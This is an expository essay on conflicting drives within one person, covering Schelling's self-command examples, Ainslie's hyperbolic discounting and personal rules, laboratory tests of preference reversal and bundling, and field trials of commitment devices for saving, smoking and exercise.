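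Thomas Scott and Stuart West modelled this process in 2019 and found that suppressors are more likely to evolve, and spread faster, when a selfish gene does more harm to the organism. A selfish gene with a small effect may escape suppression, but it makes little difference to how the organism behaves. Natural selection also tends to favour selfish genes with larger effects, which are more likely to be suppressed.

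If drives behave like genes, two evenly matched drives could stay in conflict for a long time, while a drive that harms many others would probably lose its influence. The teacher's drive toward rest might keep control of her evenings if it conflicted only with her drive toward work, but it would be weaker if staying on the couch also hurt her friendships, health and finances. The comparison is limited because genes can't notice that they are wasting resources, negotiate a truce or plan an attack.

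### Attacks on an inactive rival

A drive in a capable agent can have a planner's help, so it could act while a rival drive is inactive. As a boy, Schelling saw a film about an Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. Every night he woke up too cold to fetch the missing blanket and resolved to put it back the next evening. But he always made the decision at bedtime, when he was warm again and dreaming of Antarctica, so he left the blanket off.

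Schelling reports that Jon Elster thought usually only one of a person's selves plans ahead, while the other cares only about the current episode. A reader of *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* applied this to someone with a hangover. The motive to be productive has a reason to prevent future drinking, but the motive to drink doesn't care enough about tomorrow to resist. This should be unstable, and the far-sighted motive should eventually win. The reader suggested that many people keep drinking anyway because advertising and their friends constantly revive the motive to drink, and because partying can become part of how they see themselves, at which point that motive is no longer entirely short-sighted.

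The far-sighted drive also has difficulty making a victory permanent. A person can get rid of the television or keep no alcohol in the house, but can also buy more. Schelling notes that a residential weight-loss centre can't legally hold a client who asks to leave, even if the client signed up precisely to be kept there. A promise to oneself has no legal force, because the person who made it can always cancel it. Schelling was tempted by the idea of making such promises enforceable, but worried that the wrong self might make one first and legally protect its power to keep drinking. Binding oneself can also waste a gain that both drives would accept, as when someone who throws out the television loses the few programmes worth an evening.

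A drive could protect itself by staying constantly active, but this has drawbacks. Schelling thought that the suspense of continually resisting temptation was often worse than the deprivation, and that people gave in partly to end the suspense. Drug therapists told of addicts who, once the worst of withdrawal had passed, felt relieved just to know that no drugs were available. Constant activity would also end any separation between the drives, because they would meet in every situation and have many more chances to discover a bargain.

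Safeguards set up in advance require less vigilance. Schelling imagined a device that inflicts pain when it detects nicotine in a smoker's blood, and that the smoker can switch off only with three hours' notice. If he asks to switch it off but regains his resolve within three hours, he can cancel the request. The drive to stay healthy therefore only has to return at least once every three hours. Some people apparently use the same delay without a device and usually withdraw the request before the time is up.

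An alarm that activates a drive when something threatens it could also work, but only if the alarm recognises the threat. Taking a blanket off a warm bed doesn't make anyone cold at the time, so nothing prompted the cold boy's objections until it was too late. Attacks whose effects come much later are the hardest to detect, and a capable agent is especially good at planning them.

The most reliable safeguards may be ones that a person can't remove. In a passage from *The Society of Mind* that Sotala quotes, Marvin Minsky describes getting sleepy over a problem and staying awake by angrily imagining that a rival was about to solve it. Minsky asked why the part of him that wanted to work had to use anger and couldn't just turn off sleep. He answered that people who could turn off sleep or hunger directly would soon die, so evolution must have removed the direct connections. The drive to sleep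 doesn't need a mechanism for detecting threats from ambition, because ambition can't abolish it. An agent that could rewrite any part of itself would lack this protection, unless each of its drives could also block the rewriting.

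## Bargaining between present and future selves: the model and its laboratory tests

Schelling's boy kept leaving his blanket off because he always decided at bedtime, when he was warm. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people can reverse their decisions in this way even if the only change is how soon a reward will arrive. His theory of intertemporal bargaining treats self-control as a repeated game between a person's present and future selves. If he is right, drives in one person can reach a truce that lasts for years without merging.

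### How preferences reverse as a reward approaches

The theory starts from hyperbolic discounting, which means valuing a delayed reward by dividing it by a term that grows with the delay. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, gives the most common formula:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. Suppose the teacher values an evening of television at 50 and the benefit of having graded her papers at 100, but that benefit comes a day and a half later. Let k be 1 per day, which is steep but keeps the arithmetic simple. When the evening arrives, television is worth 50 and grading is worth 100/2.5 = 40, so she watches television. A day earlier, television was worth 50/2 = 25 and grading was worth 100/3.5, or about 29, so she planned to grade. Her preference switches half a day before the evening, although she has learned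 nothing new about either option.

Economists usually assume exponential discounting, under which each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. As two rewards get closer, their values rise but the ratio between them stays the same. If on Monday the teacher preferred grading, she would still prefer it on Tuesday evening.

Scott-Kakures's review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will* quotes a real case from the journals of the writer John Cheever. Year after year, Cheever woke at three in the morning disgusted by his drinking, and each noon he reached for the whiskey again. He had plenty of time to notice the pattern, and did, so the conflicting drives were not isolated from each other.

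Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, explains why experience doesn't eliminate one side of such a conflict. Under hyperbolic discounting, neither option wins at every distance in time. If one never won, it should eventually drop out of the set a person considers, which would be capture. But the teacher's drive toward rest wins in the evenings and her drive toward work wins when she makes plans, so both keep getting rewarded. Each also gains by predicting and forestalling the other.

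Ainslie doubts that people could solve the problem by changing their discounting directly. A child who could do this would make her birthday feel one month away instead of two, and could keep creating pleasure for herself at will. People therefore have to become patient by indirect means. Until they do, their internal division leaves them open to exploitation, unlike that of Wentworth's committee. Ainslie's example is a person who sells her winter coat every time the weather warms up and buys it back for more when the cold returns.

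### Choosing a whole series at once

One indirect way to become more patient is bundling, or settling a series of similar choices with one decision. Suppose the teacher's choice recurs every five days. The table shows what each series is worth to her on the first evening. The exponential columns use a discount rate at which a single evening of grading is also worth 40.

| Choices settled together | Television, hyperbolic | Grading, hyperbolic | Television, exponential | Grading, exponential |
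|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 58.3 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 41.9 |
| 3 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 52.5 | 42.0 |
| 4 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 52.5 | 42.0 |

With hyperbolic discounting, three choices still favour television but four favour grading, because a hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. The extra day and a half makes a large difference tonight but very little ten days from now, when television is worth 4.5 and grading is worth 8. Each later choice therefore adds more to grading's total than to television's, until together they outweigh tonight's preference for television. With exponential discounting, television is ahead by five to four in every pair, so adding more pairs never changes the order.

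### A truce enforced by self-prediction

Bundling alone does not solve the teacher's problem, because she can't make next week's choices tonight. She would most like to watch television tonight and grade on the other three evenings, which is worth 77.0 to her. But five days later she will be in the same position and will again want to start grading next time.

Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating in any one round, but everyone does worse if they all cheat than if none do. Here the players are the teacher on successive evenings. Each evening, she would like to rest now and work on all the others. If the series is long enough, she would also rather work every evening than rest every evening. Resting every evening therefore gives up a gain she would accept on any of them, so a teacher who keeps doing it is divided in the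 sense that needs explaining.

Two people playing this game can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate. A future self has no reason to retaliate against a past one, so something else must deter lapses. Ainslie argues that a lapse damages the person's confidence that she will grade in the future. If she already expects to watch television every later evening, grading tonight won't protect any future grading, and she is again comparing 50 with 40. She can avoid this by following a personal rule, under which she treats tonight's choice as a test case for all similar choices.

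The rule protects her better when it covers more evenings. Suppose that keeping it tonight ensures she will keep it later, while breaking it might make her give it up for good. Watching television gains her 10 tonight. If the rule covers four evenings, she would lose 11.0 over the other three by giving it up, so she will keep it only if a lapse is at least 91% likely to end it. If it covers ten evenings, she would lose 19.7 over the other nine, and a probability of 51% is enough.

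A thought experiment in *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2021) isolates the role of these expectations. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing this cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Refusing seems worthwhile only if her future smoking is still in doubt, and Ainslie concludes that today's choice matters to her as a precedent. Some people might refuse anyway, perhaps because they would be ashamed of breaking a promise. But the example shows how a single cigarette can matter far more than its effect on her lungs would suggest.

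Relapses also suggest that expectations matter. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, describes the "abstinence violation effect", in which someone who has resisted for a long time suddenly loses control after one lapse. In one experiment, researchers gave alcoholic volunteers either an alcoholic punch or a placebo that tasted the same. Craving depended on whether the volunteers believed they had drunk alcohol, not on whether they had. This counts against a purely chemical explanation of relapse, but the belief could have caused craving by reminding them of earlier drinking, without any loss of confidence.

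### Why the truce is not a merger

A merger would give the teacher one rate of exchange between rest and graded papers, but a personal rule leaves both drives as they were. Each evening, television is still worth 50 and grading 40, and she grades only because more than that evening seems to be at stake. Ainslie points out that someone with a habit of this kind feels a rush of pleasure when an outside event prevents it. A runner may be delighted by a storm, for example, although skipping the run without an excuse would feel like a loss. If she just preferred running, she would have no reason to welcome the storm.

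The teacher can't turn the truce into a contract because she has no way to pay or bind her future selves. Without outside help, the rule lasts only as long as keeping it seems worthwhile each time.

She can also break the rule without admitting it. Ainslie describes an alcoholic who reasons that drinking on New Year's Eve won't affect her sobriety for the rest of the year. She could use the same argument for her birthday, then a friend's birthday, then Saturdays. Some exceptions are harmless, and a rule that allowed none would waste opportunities. But she judges whether an exception is reasonable while she wants the drink.

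Clear boundaries help, as Schelling found with cigarettes. Ainslie reports that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while only 5% of overweight dieters keep weight off in the long term. He attributes the difference to the bright line between some and none, which smokers and drinkers can use but dieters can't, because they have to eat. The comparison is only suggestive, since hunger and addiction differ in many other ways.

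A person may also protect a rule by giving up on it in one area of her life. In another of Ainslie's examples, a student tries to speak in class and loses her nerve. If she keeps trying and failing, she may start to doubt her courage in general. She can limit the damage by deciding "I can't talk in class". She then gives in to her fear there but keeps her resolve in other situations. This division may persist long after she could have overcome the fear, because every attempt to speak in class would put her wider confidence at risk.

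Ainslie argues that rules can also harden into compulsions, such as workaholism and miserliness, which may last for years. If the teacher comes to see any evening off as the beginning of a collapse, she may grade when she is ill or when nothing is due. She then rests less than she would under a sensible timetable, and her work may benefit little because she grades badly when exhausted. The rule can make her sacrifice things that would have served both her drive toward rest and her drive toward work, even though the result looks like capture by the drive toward work.

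### What gives a rule its force

Ainslie's account needs an explanation of why one lapse makes the next more likely. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, argue that people don't know exactly how strong their willpower is and judge it from what they have done. If the teacher watches television on Tuesday, she concludes that she is probably the kind of person who gives in, and on Friday she is less willing to start an effort she expects to abandon.

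In their model, this works only if her memory is imperfect. If she could remember exactly how tempted she was on Tuesday, she would learn nothing more about herself from having given in. She treats the action as evidence about herself because she remembers it after the feeling has faded. A capable agent with a complete record of its own motives would therefore lose this reason to keep its rules. It might need another way to enforce them, or it might find it easier to merge its drives.

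Bénabou and Tirole also explain compulsion. Someone afraid of appearing weak to himself may treat every decision as a test of willpower, even if little is at stake and self-restraint isn't desirable. They show that this is more likely when he has little confidence in his will and can't easily check whether his excuses are genuine. They also find that outside controls can backfire, because a person who has always had to behave well never learns whether he can trust himself.

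A study by Kivetz and Simonson suggests that people sometimes want protection from their own rules. Participants chose in advance which prize they would receive if they won a lottery. About 25% chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or higher value, which could have paid for it. When the alternative to cash was credit toward grocery bills, 92% took the cash. Those who chose the luxury explained that they would otherwise have spent the money on something like rent. They were committing themselves to enjoyment in the way other people commit to saving.

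Douglas Bernheim, Debraj Ray and Sevin Yeltekin, in *Poverty and Self-Control* (2015), show that a rule can have force even if a person has nothing to learn about herself. They model a saver who overvalues the present and has limited access to credit. She keeps a rule because she expects that a lapse would lead her to overspend later, but this threat is weak if she has little wealth left to lose. In the model, people of intermediate patience can sustain saving with some rule above a certain level of wealth, but below a lower level no rule can stop them from using up their liquid wealth. Poverty can therefore keep a person divided even if her desire to save is as strong as a richer person's. Defended domains have a similar weakness, since a drive that controls nothing has little to lose in a fight.

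### Whether self-control requires several selves

Other economists explain the same behaviour with much less conflict. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, describe one patient self and a series of short-lived impulsive selves. All of them have the same preferences about today, but the impulsive selves ignore the future. The patient self can change what an impulsive self wants, though this lowers the immediate utility of both. In the savings version of the model, the patient self can also keep most of the person's money in a bank account, out of reach of the self that goes shopping. The person then spends all of a small cash windfall but saves more of an unexpected payment into the account.

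Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game between these selves leads to the same choices as a single agent would make by maximising long-term utility minus the cost of self-control. The selves don't bargain, because the patient self decides how much control is worth exerting and the impulsive selves respond. In the applications they study, the model usually gives one prediction where models of bargaining selves allow several. Ainslie considers this a weakness, since he thinks people with the same incentives can behave very differently depending on what they expect of themselves. Researchers could test this by changing only those expectations. For example, if a person learns that she broke a rule by accident, the dual-self model implies that this shouldn't affect what she does next if her options are the same, but it could destroy the truce that Ainslie describes.

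Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's model has no separate selves. Instead, a person has preferences over sets of options and may prefer a smaller set because resisting temptation makes her worse off. Suppose that grading has a merit of 10 and no temptation, while television has a merit of 4 and a temptation of 5. If both are available, the teacher picks the option with the highest combined score, which is grading, with 10 against 9. The model then subtracts the greatest temptation available, which is television's 5, so resisting it leaves her with 5. If there were no television in the house, she would have the full 10. If television's temptation rose to 8, its combined score of 12 would be the highest and she would watch it. The model would still subtract the 8, leaving her with 4.

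In both cases she would like to get rid of the television, but one consistent set of preferences explains everything she does. Wanting to remove temptations is therefore not enough to show that someone is divided. Stronger evidence would be that her plans and choices keep overturning each other, causing a loss that she would have agreed to prevent if offered a way.

Michael Bratman objects that Ainslie confuses reasons with evidence. As Scott-Kakures explains, the fact that a teacher graded yesterday may help her predict that she will grade today, but she is supposed to be deciding whether to grade, not predicting whether she will. Bratman bases self-control on planning instead. Someone who has made a sensible plan has reason not to reconsider it when temptation arrives. Ainslie notes that Bratman later accepted that people may reconsider a plan, within limits set by the regret they would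 feel for abandoning it.

Bratman's account fits a person who still endorses her plan while she is tempted, and such a person is close to having merged her drives. It is less clear how the account would help someone like Cheever, who reconsidered his resolution every day at noon. Ainslie thinks a resolution has to withstand reconsideration while the temptation is present, because everyone eventually reconsiders.

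### Testing whether preferences reverse

Pigeons reverse their preferences much as the hyperbolic formula predicts. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave each of six hungry pigeons 40 to 45 one-minute trials a day. The birds preferred a larger, later reward when both were some time away, but switched to a smaller, sooner one when it was close. In an earlier experiment by Ainslie, pecking a red key brought a small reward quickly, while waiting brought a larger one. Some pigeons learned to peck a green key whose only effect was to stop the red key from appearing. The pigeons can't have been trying to please the experimenters or follow a social norm, so those motives are unlikely to be the only causes of preference reversals and commitment.

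People also reverse their preferences in some experiments. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) offered 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delays. As both rewards came closer, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller one.

A more direct test is to ask the same people again later. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes how Read's team did this with 201 Americans. They chose between $20 in three weeks and $21 in five weeks, then chose again three weeks later, when the $20 was available immediately. As many people became more patient as became less so, and slightly fewer took the $20 when it was immediate. Hyperbolic discounting predicts the opposite, although the extra dollar may have been too small to create much conflict.

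Ainslie reports that people regularly reversed their preferences when the reward was relief from a loud noise, but not when experimenters paid them small sums over a single session. They did reverse their preferences for money when the delays lasted weeks or years. One explanation for the single-session results is that people rarely enjoy money at the moment they receive it. This suggests that laboratory tests with small payments could miss conflicts over food, rest or effort.

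In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger compared how strongly people favor the present when choosing about money and about effort. They used a simpler formula that David Laibson made popular among economists. It discounts exponentially, but also multiplies every reward that isn't immediate by a factor β. A β of 1 means no special preference for the present, and lower values mean a stronger preference. Over seven weeks, 102 students in Berkeley divided tedious computer tasks between an earlier and a later date, first in advance and again on the earlier date. They also divided payments between dates. The researchers estimated β at about 0.97 for money and 0.89 for effort. Students who postponed more work on the earlier date were more likely to want a binding commitment to their original plan.

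In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (2021), Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. On average, people gave extra weight to the present, but the results varied widely, mostly according to whether the reward was money. They also found signs that researchers had selectively reported stronger effects, and correcting for this reduced the difference between money and other rewards. Reversals therefore seem to be real but modest in most experiments, and far smaller than in the example of the teacher, where k was set at 1 per day for convenience.

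In studies of financial choices that Ainslie cites, exponential curves fit the choices of about half of the adults better than hyperbolic curves did. He thinks these people began life with hyperbolic preferences and learned to compensate, perhaps by following a personal rule to value money consistently. This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because Ainslie can attribute preference reversals to hyperbolic discounting and their absence to a successful rule. Researchers could distinguish a learned rule from a real merger of drives by offering consistent people a good excuse for impatience. People who were only following a rule should use the excuse, while those whose drives had merged should not need it.

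Even a clear reversal doesn't prove that the person has conflicting drives. In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie says that none of the 26 commentators on his article appeared to dispute hyperbolic discounting, but some thought that other models could predict the same behaviour. One is that people treat delay as risk. Someone who suspects that a reward might never arrive has good reason to take a smaller one now, and may change her mind as she learns how reliable the offer is. Another is that "hot" emotional systems overvalue whatever is immediately available, while "cool" systems value it more steadily. Ainslie objects to this second model that many people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years no longer preferred the $50 when both payments were three years further off. A hot system is unlikely to explain their original preference,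 because even the $50 was a year away.

*Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021), one of the commentaries, accepts much of Ainslie's account of willpower but argues that he gives discounting too much weight. Animals rarely face choices between options that differ only in timing, and people use culturally learned methods of quantifying risk to turn uncertainty into solvable problems. On this view, people might become internally divided, and resolve the division, for reasons that have little to do with the shape of a discount curve.

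### Testing whether bundles and rules work

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling with undergraduates in 2001. As Ainslie describes the experiment, they first used an auction to find the smallest immediate payment that each student preferred to a larger, later one. Some students then made five such choices several days apart, while others made a single choice that settled all five. Those who made a single choice were much more likely to choose the larger, later payments, and the researchers found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

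Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats in 2003. The rats chose between a small amount of sugar water sooner and a larger amount later. The researchers set the amounts so that the rats had little preference between the two options. The rats chose the larger amount more often when one choice determined the next three trials than when they chose on every trial. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so this result supports the claim that bundling works through the way animals value delayed rewards.

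Neither result shows that the curve must be hyperbolic, because Laibson's formula can also produce bundling. If β is 0.4 and there is no other discounting, the teacher values one evening of television at 50 and one evening of grading at 40. For two evenings, television is worth 50 + 20 = 70 and grading is worth 40 + 40 = 80, so bundling works faster than in Ainslie's model. Ainslie replies that this is possible only if a person already discounts the distant future very little, which is part of what a theory of self-control has to explain. He considers rewards of 10 that arrive every ten units of time, discounted so steeply that the first is worth only 1 in advance. Four of them together are worth 1.11 with an exponential curve and 2.15 with a hyperbolic one. With ten rewards, the exponential total is still 1.11, but the hyperbolic total is 3.08. The rats are therefore a better test than the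 students, provided that rats discount steeply over all delays.

The binding choices in these experiments also differ from personal rules, which nobody enforces. Kirby and Guastello came closer to testing such rules when they had a third group of students make each choice separately but suggested to them that their current choice predicted their later ones. According to Ainslie, this suggestion made the students moderately more patient, though a binding choice had a larger effect. He later described the effects of bundling in short series with small rewards as "not dramatic".

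Some consumer researchers have proposed that seeing a choice as one of a series can even weaken self-control, making people more likely to indulge today. The teacher's preferred plan, worth 77.0, shows why this could happen, because expecting to grade next time makes it easier to watch television now. Thinking of tonight's choice as part of a series therefore helps her only if she sees it as a test case for later choices, and not as the last exception before a fresh start.

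People may not naturally see their present choices as a guide to their future ones. In an experiment that Ainslie describes, Yaouanq and Schwardmann had 200 adults perform long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. Two days before each task, the participants said how much they intended to do and how much they expected to do. They also predicted how far they would revise these figures after the first task. They showed little awareness that their first performance would help predict their second. Ainslie objects that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their intentions as resolutions. He may be right, but then the evidence for his central mechanism is mainly thought experiments, reports of relapse and the moderate effect of a suggestion.

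Some self-control doesn't seem to involve bargaining. In his 2021 article, Ainslie separates resolve, which relies on treating a choice as a test case, from suppression, which means keeping attention away from a temptation or blocking its appeal. He compares resolve to saving an unpopular measure in a legislature by attaching it to a larger, more popular bill, and suppression to saving it by refusing to let its opponents speak. In one experiment he cites, researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. People then chose the sooner reward more often, although they valued the two rewards as they had before. This suggests that suppression can determine which drive controls behaviour without settling the conflict between drives. Ainslie thinks it can't do so for long, because people eventually re-evaluate what they are doing.

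The commentaries published with Ainslie's article raise doubts about how well people use either method. *Willpower is overrated* points out that in some studies of everyday life, people who tried to resist temptation succeeded less than half the time. Bermúdez, in *Willpower needs tactical skill*, argues that Ainslie doesn't explain how people choose the right method for each situation, notice when they need it and check whether it is working. If this takes skill, some people may stay divided because they negotiate poorly, even though a stable truce is available to them. Elpida Tzafestas adds in another commentary that persisting in a good course has the same structure as persisting in an addiction. A drive toward drinking could therefore have its own rules and precedents, which would make a truce harder to establish.

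When a rule is completely credible, however, keeping it may take almost no effort. Ainslie cites studies by Dar and colleagues of Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath and flight attendants who never smoke during flights. Both groups had strong urges to smoke at other times but none during these periods. Religion and airline rules helped enforce these limits, so the smokers were not relying on private resolutions alone. But their drive to smoke hadn't disappeared, since it returned when the Sabbath or the flight ended. A truce this easy to keep could last for decades, partly because it gives people so little reason to look for anything better.

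## Weakness of will in daily life: surveys and field trials

Surveys and field trials give better evidence than laboratory experiments on whether a conflict between drives lasts for years in someone who knows about it and has good reason to end it. Laboratory experiments last for hours or weeks, which is too short to show this, while surveys and field trials concern choices that people face for much of their lives, such as whether to smoke, save money or pick up a phone.

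### A week of desires

In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a device that beeped seven times a day for a week. At each beep, participants reported any desire they had felt in the past half-hour. They rated how strong it was and how much it conflicted with their other goals, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep or something to drink. About 47% conflicted at least mildly with another goal, but only 9% did so strongly.

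The participants tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on 17% of the desires they resisted and on 70% of the others. Resistance therefore failed for about 7% of all desires, or nearly three times per person over the week. The real number of failures was probably higher, since the seven half-hours sampled each day cover only a quarter of a 14-hour day.

The number of these failures does not measure how often people acted akratically. Eating part of a chocolate bar counted as acting on the desire for it. A conflict meant only that the person saw some reason to hold back, so someone who resisted a cake and then ate it may have decided it was worth eating. The figure also leaves out calm lapses like Austin's with the ice cream, because they involve no resistance.

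How much conflict people felt depended partly on where they were. On a scale from 0 to 4, it averaged 1.58 at work and 0.87 in other people's homes, even after the researchers allowed for the type of desire. Context-bound drives could produce this pattern, if a drive toward work conflicts with the desire to nap when someone is at the office but not when they are at a friend's home. But a nap at the office is also more likely to cause trouble, so a person with one consistent set of trade-offs would feel more conflict there too.

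The effects of alcohol are harder to explain with a single set of trade-offs. When participants were very drunk, trying to resist a desire lowered their chance of acting on it only from 66% to 55%. They also reported more conflict than when they were sober, so they had not simply stopped caring about their other goals. This suggests that control of behavior can pass from one drive to another while the first is still active. It doesn't show that the same two drives will still conflict a year later.

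Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) compared types of desire in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*. The desire for sleep caused twice as much conflict as the desire for food, and people resisted it 61% of the time, compared with 44% for food. Yet they gave in to 22% of the desires for food that they resisted and only 15% of those for sleep. Opportunity may explain part of the difference, since it is quicker and easier to have a snack than to find somewhere to nap. How often resistance fails is therefore a poor measure of how divided a person is.

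### Smokers who want to stop

Smoking is a better case for studying persistence, because most smokers know it harms them and face the same choice many times a day. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues) analysed a US national survey from 2022. Of the 28.8 million adults who smoked, about two thirds wanted to quit. Roughly half had tried in the past year, and fewer than one in ten had succeeded. *Quitting Smoking Among Adults* gives almost the same figures for 2015.

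The most recent official figures are for 2024. *Increase successful quit attempts in adults who smoke*, a page from the US government's disease prevention office (ODPHP), shows that success in quitting has become more common since 2020, when the rate was 8.5%. ODPHP reports that attempts to quit have not become more common.

| Year | Wanted to quit | Tried in the past year | Recently succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
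| 2015 | 68.0% | 55.4% | 7.4% |
| 2022 | 67.7% | 53.3% | 8.8% |
| 2024 (adjusted for age) | – | 54.9% | 11.4% |

ODPHP's *Data Methodology* defines "success" as having stopped between six months and a year before the interview. Someone who stopped three months before it has tried but doesn't yet count as having succeeded, so dividing the last column by the one before it does not give the success rate of an attempt.

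Even if every smoker had an 11.4% chance of quitting each year, the higher rate for 2024, and nobody relapsed, about 30% would still be smoking after ten years. But each survey samples different people, so the surveys don't show that any particular person has wanted to quit for a decade. The breakdown by age is more informative. In 2022, 70% of smokers aged 45 to 64 wanted to quit, but only 5.6% of that age group had recently done so. Many of them had probably smoked since their youth, long enough to notice the conflict.

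Wanting to quit smoking and failing still doesn't pass the test of the missed gain, because quitting would satisfy the drive toward health but frustrate the drive to smoke. Repeated failed attempts come closer to passing. A smoker who quits for a week every January suffers withdrawal and is soon smoking as much as before, which serves neither drive well. A nicotine patch might serve both better, since it supplies some of what the smoker craves without the smoke. Yet only 38% of Americans who tried to quit used any medication or counselling, and only 20% of those without health insurance did. Some who used neither may have found that a patch doesn't replace the pleasure of smoking. For others, the obstacle was probably an ordinary coordination cost, such as the price of treatment or the trouble of arranging it.

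### Paying to restrict oneself

A smoker who can't enforce an agreement with herself could ask someone else to enforce it. Economists call this a commitment device, and several trials have offered one to ordinary people. If a person's drives stay in conflict mainly because she can't enforce a bargain between them, commitment devices should be popular and effective.

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a field trial with 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines. After surveying them, the researchers offered 710, chosen at random, a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a chosen goal, and 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients who received the offer than in the control group. Women who were more patient about distant rewards than about immediate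 ones were especially likely to accept, as one would expect if they wanted protection from their own later choices.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) point out in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* that a locked account can also keep money away from a spouse or give the saver an excuse not to lend to relatives. Someone with no inner conflict about saving could want the account for either reason.

Giné and his co-authors tested a contract to help smokers quit. Bank employees on the Philippine island of Mindanao approached 2,000 smokers in the street and offered 781 of them a savings account. Those who signed up deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, the bank gave it to charity. Only 83 people, or 11%, signed up. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income,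 and two thirds of them failed the test and lost their money.

The offer nevertheless seems to have helped. Six months after the contracts ended, the researchers gave everyone they could find a surprise test, with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which 9% to 15% passed, depending on how the researchers treated people who missed the test.

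Signing the contract may not explain the whole effect. In the largest part of the trial, 11.5% of people offered the contract passed the later test, compared with 8.5% of the control group, counting everyone who missed it as a smoker. Only 49 of the 515 people offered the contract in this part had signed it, and nine of those 49 passed. Even if none of the nine would have quit otherwise, they account for less than two of the three percentage points. The rest must come from people who turned the contract down, or from chance. Giné and his co-authors suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more attractive or more feasible.

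In this trial, the researchers also gave another 603 smokers cards with pictures of a diseased lung, rotten teeth or a sick child, and encouraged them to keep the cards where they usually smoked. Almost everyone took a card, but there was little sign that the cards helped people quit. If smokers stayed divided because they forgot about their health whenever they wanted a cigarette, reminders should have made more difference. But this was a weak test, because only 6% were actively using the cards a year later.

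Convenience also strongly affected demand. In the first city, the bank decided at random whether an employee would collect clients' deposits each week or clients would have to take them to a branch. Roughly a fifth of those offered visits signed up, against 4% of the others. A weekly trip to the bank is a small inconvenience for giving up cigarettes, yet it deterred most of the interested smokers. This is good evidence that small obstacles to coordination can prevent an agreement, although the visits may also have appealed to smokers who wanted someone to keep an eye on them.

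Most smokers refused the contract even with the visits. About 73% of those offered it wanted to stop at some time in their lives, but only 18% wanted to stop now, and a contract that starts immediately has little appeal to someone who wants to stop later. Hyperbolic discounting would explain why these smokers keep putting off stopping, but so would a settled preference for smoking combined with a vague wish to be the kind of person who doesn't smoke.

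### Contracts that people buy and then break

In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), the economist Anett John describes another trial in the Philippines, with 913 people on low incomes. Some were offered a contract to save a regular amount, and they could choose both the amount and the penalty for missing payments. Offering the contract greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55% of those who signed broke it and paid the penalty.

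John's explanation is that many clients knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it. Someone who expects only a mild temptation to spend will choose a small penalty. When the temptation turns out to be strong, she spends the money and pays the penalty too, which leaves her worse off than if she had never signed. People who seemed to understand their own inconsistency well were less likely to sign up, and less likely to default if they did. Lost income or an illness in the family could also cause defaults, and those defaults would not be evidence of a conflict between drives.

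The smokers in Mindanao were overconfident too. Before learning whether they would receive an offer, 56% of the control group said they would quit within six months. A year later, at most 15% passed the test. Of those who signed the contract, 74% had expected to quit within six months, and about a third passed. Clients who failed made an average of seven deposits, compared with 21 for those who passed, so many had apparently given up long before the test. A smoker who expects to fail has an obvious reason to stop adding to money she will lose, so this pattern can be explained without supposing a drive to smoke that works to avoid any further stake in quitting.

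In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested whether buying a commitment is a sign of self-awareness. They offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of the people who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. A conflict between drives does not easily explain why someone would want both. Some participants probably misunderstood the offers, had no clear idea what they were worth, or felt they ought to say yes.

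Gym members' willingness to sign was also only weakly related to how inconsistent they were, or thought they were. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers made people more aware of the gap between their plans and their behaviour. This fits John's finding that self-aware people were less likely to sign, but not the pattern among the women in the first savings trial. Demand for commitment therefore can't be used to measure internal division, since people may sign out of confusion, or refuse because they know their own drives well and expect to break the contract.

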